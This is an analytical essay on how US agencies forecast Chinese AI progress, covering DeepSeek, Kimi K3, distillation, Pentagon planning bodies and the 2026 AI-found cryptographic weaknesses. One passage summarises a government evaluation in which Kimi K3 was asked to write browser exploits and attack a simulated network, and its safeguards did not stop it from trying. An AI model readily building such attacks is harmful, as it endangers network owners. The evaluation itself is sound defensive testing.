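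An analyst of AI could make a similar mistake by counting a laboratory's chips and assuming it uses them as an American company would. Such an analyst would have underestimated what DeepSeek could train. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. Its engineers rewrote low-level software to reduce the time the chips spent waiting for data from one another, which a company with better chips had less reason to do.

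Analysts can also overestimate a rival by assuming it shares the goals of some American companies, which spend heavily on reaching superhuman AI as soon as possible. According to the documents Reuters reviewed, Beijing has encouraged distillation partly to get small, cheap models into factories. A government with that aim might not think it was losing even if its country's models fell further behind on the hardest benchmarks.

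Qian describes a related habit of treating resources as if they were capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips it can't use the surplus to build better AI. Prominent researchers have returned to China from American companies, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian has a reason to play down the Chinese threat, because he wants to make it easier to slow AI development, but these points are useful checks on any forecast.

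Staff who know only American AI companies are likely to share the same assumptions about how a Chinese laboratory works. An agency can guard against this mirror-imaging by asking someone who has worked in a Chinese laboratory, or who reads its engineers' papers in Chinese, to argue for a different explanation of what the laboratory is doing.

### Starting from American weaknesses

A general lag in months does not reveal whether a rival can do one particular dangerous thing. In *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), a committee of the National Research Council proposed a method for the Defense Intelligence Agency that starts from the harm a technology could do. It has five steps:

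1. Focus: choose an American military capability whose loss would matter.
2. Identify: list the technologies a rival could use to defeat it, and the signs that someone is developing them.
3. Assess: judge how easily the rival could get each technology, how mature it is, and how serious the consequences would be.
4. Prioritise: rank the technologies by those judgements.
5. Task: tell collectors which signs to look for.

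Suppose the capability is keeping intruders out of military networks, and the technology is an AI model that can break into them unaided. In July 2026, British and American testers gathered some of the evidence the third step would need. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, even though in June the administration had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing assessments.

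The testers gave Kimi K3 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write working attacks. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, the ability to run code of its own choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models achieved it in 20 on average. In a simulated company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

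Moonshot's model would be easy to access, since the company planned to publish the weights, although running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters requires expensive hardware. The model was moderately mature, because it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network. Its consequences for a well-defended military network would probably be limited for now. An agency following the committee's method might therefore ask collectors to watch for a Chinese model that can run its own code on a target, and for military units that practise with one.

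For someone defending a network, this method is more useful than another estimate of the average gap. Its main weakness is the second step, because nobody can list a technology they haven't imagined. The method could also miss a model that mainly speeds up AI research, because the committee wrote for a military agency and started from military capabilities. Such a model would threaten the overall American lead before it threatened any particular weapon or network.

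### DeepSeek in the winter of 2024–25

DeepSeek's releases in the winter of 2024–25 are a good test of whether analysts could have foreseen an advance. The company, owned by a Chinese hedge fund, had already set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024 with its V2 model. On 20 November it let the public try an early version of R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. It published V3 with a detailed technical paper on 26 December, and R1 itself on 20 January 2025. American technology stocks fell sharply on 27 January. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss at $1 trillion.

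DeepSeek had come close to the lead without taking it, according to scores that Epoch AI calculated later. V3 (133.1) was slightly better than Google's leading model from three months earlier (132.7). R1 (139.7) scored between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview from September 2024 (135.8) and o1 from December (142.7).

The claim that caused the most excitement was V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million. Anyone with the paper could have checked it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and token:

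6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or about 10 billion seconds. Each chip would then have done about 330 trillion calculations a second, roughly a third of the H800's theoretical maximum in a standard number format. That is normal for a large training run, so the claim was plausible. At $2 an hour, the chip time would cost $5.6 million.

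But the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek wrote in the same paper that it had left out earlier research and experiments, and the figure also excluded the cost of buying the chips. Many commentators still compared it with American companies' entire budgets. An analyst who had worked through the paper in the last week of December would have had about a month to tell officials that DeepSeek was good and efficient, but not nearly as cheap as people would soon think.

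Officials had given the public little warning. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI. She was probably exaggerating, since the widest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months. In October 2024, Biden wrote in NSM-25 that competitors were "working hard to catch up". That was correct but too general to suggest which company to watch or when. After the market fell, Trump called DeepSeek's model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

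DeepSeek surprised investors and the press mostly because they weren't paying attention, since they had a month to read the V3 paper and a week to try R1. It is harder to say whether the same was true of the government. Analysts may have written good classified warnings that nobody acted on, as happened with Sputnik, or they may have missed the company altogether. Open sources also left important questions unanswered, such as how many chips DeepSeek had and whether it had trained on American models' answers. If the intelligence agencies couldn't answer those questions either, they had failed to collect the necessary intelligence.

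In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the model upset estimates that China was 6–12 months behind. The newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate from 6–9 months to 3–5. But thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth place on another ranking as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

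Part of the trouble may be that the best Chinese model often comes from a different company than the previous best. An agency that assigned more analysts to DeepSeek after the shock of January 2025 could still have been surprised by Moonshot. Tracking progress across all Chinese developers would probably have helped more.

### How much distillation explains

Analysts who want to forecast China's progress need to know how much of it comes from copying. In their September advisory, American agencies called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategies. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

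Reuters' documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how much it contributes. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used them to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. NDTV adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

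DeepSeek's account of R1 supports the view that Chinese companies also make real advances. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers described training the model largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. They denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models but acknowledged that web pages in their training data contained some of those models' answers. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this account, and the September advisory contradicts it.

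Mozilla put China's lag in AI at three to six months in September, and Tom's Hardware reports that it might grow to nine. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, but the United States also made it harder to rent chips in Asia this autumn, so a wider gap would not show which measure had worked.

Comparing skills could help to separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of losing access to American models' answers. A chip shortage should slow Chinese progress in most areas. Losing the answers should do more damage in skills such as long programming projects, where good examples are expensive to produce, than in mathematics, where a computer can check the model's own attempts. V4's results already fit that pattern to some extent, with strong mathematics and weaker programming on PortBench, but the laboratory may simply have given mathematics a higher priority.

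Distillation probably explains some of the speed with which Chinese companies follow American ones, but there is no good public evidence of how much. The officials who call it the main cause also want stricter controls, while Chinese developers want credit for their own work. Blocking distillation could widen the gap for years if the officials are right, but it might gain the United States only a few months if most of the progress comes from Chinese research.

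### Estimates, the Annual Threat Assessment and net assessment

Analysts have to turn this evidence into a judgement that an official can use. ODNI's standards require them to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in that judgement. For example, analysts might judge it "very likely" (an 80 to 95% chance) that a Chinese company will match today's best public American model within a year. They might have only moderate confidence in that judgement because they know the history of released models well but have little information about Chinese chip supplies. An official who knows why confidence is limited can ask agencies to collect more intelligence on chips.

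The most prominent public product is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the DNI gives Congress. In the March 2025 edition, two months after R1's release, the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also noted that many Chinese models had appeared rapidly. They did not estimate how far behind those models were, or say what was holding them back or what would change the agencies' judgment. The 2030 judgment is about China's ambitions, which Qian warns against mistaking for achievements.

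The Annual Threat Assessment covers every major foreign threat in a few dozen pages, and US intelligence agencies traditionally assess other countries rather than their own. A net assessment compares the United States with a rival. The Pentagon had an office for such comparisons from 1973 until March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it dissolved and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

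The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the DNI to order regular net assessments of important technologies, using knowledge from companies in the United States and allied countries. Officials would brief Congress and the public on them every year, alongside the Annual Threat Assessment. The assessments are meant to find gaps between American and foreign capabilities and guide policy and spending. For AI, such an assessment could include a range for the lag, the tests used to estimate it, and separate comparisons of the two countries in chips, military use and hacking.

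Publishing an estimate of how far foreign AI lags behind American AI would show foreign developers which of their weaknesses the agencies had noticed, and American companies would worry about what it revealed about their unreleased models. The estimate would also attract political pressure, since advocates of faster development would want a small number and defenders of current export controls might want a large one. Officials could publish the method and broad conclusions but keep the evidence secret.

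A yearly report would also be out of date quickly, given that Kimi K3 lost six places in two months. Quarterly updates to the main figures would help, with a longer report once a year. The American half of the comparison might be the hardest to obtain, because it depends on what the companies agree to show.

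## How AI assessments change agency plans

An estimate of what AI can do is useful only if it reaches someone who can change a plan because of it. Suppose analysts judge that within a year a Chinese model will be able to break into the kind of network the American military uses to order fuel. The officer who runs the network can disconnect part of it the same day, but replacing its equipment takes money that Congress must approve. The analysts can't request that money, because intelligence agencies by tradition inform decisions without recommending them, so someone on the Pentagon's staff has to turn the judgement into a budget proposal.

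### Who can act, and how fast

The most important judgements reach the president through the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary that ODNI coordinates. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the brief to include the best outside research on technology. In October 2026 Trump gave the DNI another route to him, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton leads with the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of OPM and the Federal Trade Commission. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). It had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). But Trump described its job mainly as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups, so it may spend little time on foreign AI.

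Some decisions take days and others take years.

| Decision | Who makes it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn network owners and list urgent fixes | NSA | Days or weeks |
| Plan computing power for the security agencies | The president's science adviser and budget director | 90 days to write, years to build |
| Revise an agency's rules on AI | Agency head | At least once a year |
| Forecast advanced AI and plan for it across the Pentagon | AI Futures Steering Committee | 13 months from law to report |
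| Assess the main AI systems the Pentagon uses | A Pentagon team | About two years from the law |
| Pay for a new project through the normal budget | President and Congress | Often about two years |
| Replace vulnerable encryption on all national security systems | Owners of the systems | Until 2035 |

In the year after Congress ordered the Pentagon forecast, Anthropic alone released Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.2. The NSA can respond to each new model with a warning, but officials who plan data centres or budgets need a forecast several years ahead, because a measurement of today's models will be out of date before the equipment arrives.

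### Policy reviews and the computing roadmap

In NSPM-11, Trump told the heads of intelligence agencies to review their AI guidance every year. The Pentagon must update its directive on autonomous weapons by 3 September 2026 and review it yearly after that. An agency head may change a rule sooner, but if nobody does, staff could spend most of a year following a rule that a new model has made obsolete.

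Trump also told his science adviser and budget director to work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA on a roadmap for the agencies' computing power, due by 3 September. It should include secure AI facilities and a range for testing AI on national security tasks, if Congress provides the money. The White House text does not require anyone to publish the roadmap.

Planners can't write a good roadmap without a forecast of AI progress. If a secure data centre takes three years to build and the agencies' needs double every year, one sized for today's needs will open with an eighth of the capacity required. Planners who expect too much growth will spend billions of dollars on chips that sit idle.

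### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress assigned a group of senior Pentagon officials to turn forecasts of advanced AI into plans. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the law, which required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Other members include the deputy chiefs of the armed services, the chief financial officer and the under secretary for intelligence. Unlike most groups that study the future of AI, the committee has members who influence large budgets.

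The committee must forecast how AI might develop towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It must assess whether rivals are pursuing AGI and how they might use AI, and develop ways to defend against them. It must also write a strategy for the Pentagon's own use of such systems, with measurable goals for use in budget decisions. Congress did not define AGI in the section, so the members have to agree on a definition.

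The committee must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The president's fiscal 2028 budget is legally due the next day, so the findings will come too late to shape that request unless members pass them to budget staff earlier. The committee closes at the end of 2027.

It is unclear whether the committee has done anything. *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, though the Pentagon does not have to announce its creation or meetings. The committee has published no findings since. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget, and that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Busy members may send subordinates, who could write something that satisfies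 Congress and put off the difficult disagreements. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing within 60 days, and Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even a few members of Congress could help.

Their worry has a recent precedent. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the officials who organised it were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four Pentagon organisations told GAO they had problems during those months that more collaboration could have helped with, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The steering committee's members are more senior than the council's, so they will be harder to ignore, but their meetings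 will also be harder to arrange.

### War games

A war game lets officials practise a decision before they need to make it. In June 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA team playing foreign hackers broke into Pentagon networks with freely available tools. Even after this demonstration, the Pentagon didn't set up a joint task force to defend its networks until December 1998, about eighteen months later. It acted partly because real intruders, who turned out to be teenagers, had also got in.

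Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about advanced AI in which players run governments and companies. After 43 games over four years, its organisers reported in 2024 that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions are weak evidence of what real governments would do, because they come from the organisers' impressions and depend partly on rules the organisers wrote. A game like this may be more useful for finding gaps in intelligence. An agency could note what information the players asked for and didn't have, then try to collect it.

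### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

Findings about encryption in 2026 did change plans, and outsiders can follow many of the steps. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never shared a secret communicate privately, and lets a device check who wrote a software update. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used cipher, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very slow. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates using the physics of very small particles, could recover them quickly. Governments have therefore been preparing to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

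The US government already required all new equipment for national security systems to use approved quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and every such system to be resistant by 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. In June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to move the most valuable federal systems to such methods by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). Each agency had 30 days to name an official to lead the work (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026).

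VandeHei reports that the AI companies that began briefing the NSA and CAISI that summer had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA later asked the two companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies confirmed the request.

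On 1 October the NSA (2026) announced new post-quantum measures for national security systems. It presented them as protection against quantum computers, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies' findings influenced the measures.

Then the public warnings came within a week:

- 30 November: Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Experts said it fell far short of breaking either one.
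- 2 December: the NSA urged owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. In a joint statement with two other offices, it disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use.
- 3 December: Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published attack. His agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.
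- 5 December: OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government.

The companies did not name the affected ciphers, and Whitehouse would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long officials took to respond. The first conversations may have come up to five months before the public warning.

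Some delay in going public was reasonable. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, but a cipher with a mathematical weakness can't be repaired, so owners have to replace it. Announcing a weakness also gives rivals a reason to search for it. VandeHei reports that the NSA went public sooner than even the companies expected.

Nicholas DiCola of the security firm Zero Networks thinks a rumour that AI had cracked a common version of RSA prompted the warning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The New York Times reports that the NSA had asked for the pause before the rumour spread, so the rumour can't explain the agency's concern, though it may have affected the warning's timing.

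### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of when to start replacing a cipher. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the years the migration will take, and z the years until a rival can break the cipher. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

People keep using the old cipher until the migration ends in year y, and each message they send must stay secret for x years. A rival can record these messages when they are sent and read them in year z. Messages sent after year z − x and before year y are exposed, because they must still be secret in year z. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

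An agency might have information that must stay secret for ten years and plan to finish replacing the cipher that protects it in nine, at the end of 2035. Information encrypted just before the replacement would have to stay secret until 19 years from now, so the schedule works if experts expect the cipher to last 20 years. If new evidence cuts their estimate to 12 years, the schedule is too slow. These numbers are illustrative, since the NSA has not published its own estimate.

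| Situation | x + y | z | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate, migration by end of 2035 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 20 | None |
| New estimate, migration by end of 2035 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 12 | Seven years' worth |
| New estimate, migration by end of 2030 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 12 | Two years' worth |
| New estimate, migration by end of 2028 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 12 | None |

In the second row, the cipher has 12 years left, yet the old schedule would expose every message sent from the end of 2028 to the end of 2035. Officials can therefore deny an immediate threat and ask owners to hurry without contradicting themselves.

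The right deadline also varies between systems. Orders for moving a ship next week need to stay secret only briefly, so they would be safe under the old schedule even with the new estimate. The name of a human source may need protection for 50 years. That is longer than the estimated time until the encryption can be broken, so a rival who recorded old messages will be able to read them while they still matter. Faster migration would protect only messages sent after the switch to new encryption.

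The calculation is different for digital signatures because it depends on how long a device stays in use. A device checks a signature before it accepts new software, so someone who can forge signatures could make it run anything. A radio bought in 2027 with the old signature check built into its hardware might serve until 2045, seven years after the cipher fails in this example. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists such signatures among the NSA's priorities because owners may be unable to update them after purchase.

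AI makes z, the time until current encryption can be broken, harder to estimate. Engineers can follow progress towards a large quantum computer because someone has to build the machine, but a model could find a mathematical shortcut with far fewer visible signs. Agencies can rely less on that estimate by reducing y, the time they need to switch ciphers. An agency that can switch in one year needs much less warning than one that takes nine. The NSA therefore wants systems with "cryptographic agility", meaning enough spare processing power and memory to switch ciphers again. Agencies that can switch quickly would also be better prepared if one of the new standards proved weak. Anthropic's theoretical attack makes that possibility more plausible.

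### How the plans changed

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their deadlines the most. In the joint statement OpenAI published, they promised to switch to the new standards by mid-2027, years sooner than planned, starting with their most critical systems. Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* that they are also adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

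The NSA told system owners to list where they use vulnerable ciphers, require the new standards in purchases, plan to replace hardware, and isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately. But the joint statement gave no specific timelines, as The Paypers notes. Britain kept its existing target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that such deadlines "aren't optional".

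The companies know the weaknesses best, so their hurry may be the best public clue to how serious the weaknesses are. But the clue is ambiguous, because the companies run fairly new systems that their own engineers can update, while the Pentagon has weapons and radios that are decades old. A company could reasonably choose a 2027 deadline for a problem that a government plans to fix by 2030.

### A warning from the companies

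According to the public record, this warning came from companies that chose to give it, but a foreign laboratory could have made the same discovery first. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too. A Chinese laboratory would be more likely to tell Beijing than Washington, and the NSA would then have had to learn of the discovery by spying.

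If Chinese models are four to nine months behind, a Chinese laboratory might match last summer's American models between late 2026 and spring 2027. This estimate is very rough. The lag could be shorter because Chinese models seem to do relatively well at mathematics, or longer because the American discoveries came from unreleased models.

Intelligence officials feared that China might also steal the companies' work, which is a reason to do less of it. But the companies cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A complete pause would also leave the NSA less certain about z, the number it most needs to set a schedule. The small team the agency reportedly proposed looks like a reasonable compromise, as long as the team continues its research.

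### Why warnings go unused

Many sensible precautions turn out to be unnecessary. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when the probability p of that loss satisfies p × L > C. If the loss is 20 times the cost, leaders should act on any probability above 5%. A leader who acted on many warnings at about that level would take an unnecessary precaution about 19 times in 20, so the policy would look bad even though it was correct.

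False alarms make later warnings less persuasive. After Sputnik, many American officials and politicians expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, but by September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if people act on it. If everyone replaces their ciphers before quantum computers can break them, nobody will see the attack. Whitehouse rejected the related argument that quantum computers able to break encryption "may never turn up".

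The budget calendar is another obstacle. Federal agencies start preparing their requests well over a year before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. By the time of the NSA's warning, agencies had largely settled their requests for fiscal 2028. A new project left out of those requests would have to wait for fiscal 2029, which begins 22 months after the warning. Congress also often passes spending bills late, and the temporary funding used in the meantime usually excludes new projects.

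Officials can move faster by shifting money between accounts, which requires Congress's approval for larger sums, or by making an emergency request, as the White House did for classified data centres. However, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes concern in Congress that the Pentagon has neglected flexible powers it received in recent years. The Senate's bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

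Leaders may also distrust the forecast or dislike what it implies. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and opposition to it a "SICK conspiracy". In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, acknowledged AI's risks but rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Some scepticism is fair, since the companies that warn about AI also profit when people believe it is powerful.

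Yet the same administration acted on the cryptography warning. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, and the NSA employs mathematicians who could check them. Officials only needed to speed up an existing migration plan, and doing so would not slow American AI.

A warning that AI research is accelerating has few of these advantages. Mathematicians can't verify it, the evidence is mostly inside the companies, and one obvious response is the slowdown that Trump rejects. Agencies could make such warnings easier to act on by deciding in advance how they would respond. The Special Competitive Studies Project recommends regularly updated contingency plans for foreign cyberattacks, and agencies could write similar plans for advances in AI. A plan might list which networks to isolate if a foreign open-weight model passes a particular hacking test. Officials would still have to decide whether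 to carry out the plan, but they could discuss its drawbacks before anyone was arguing about a particular model.
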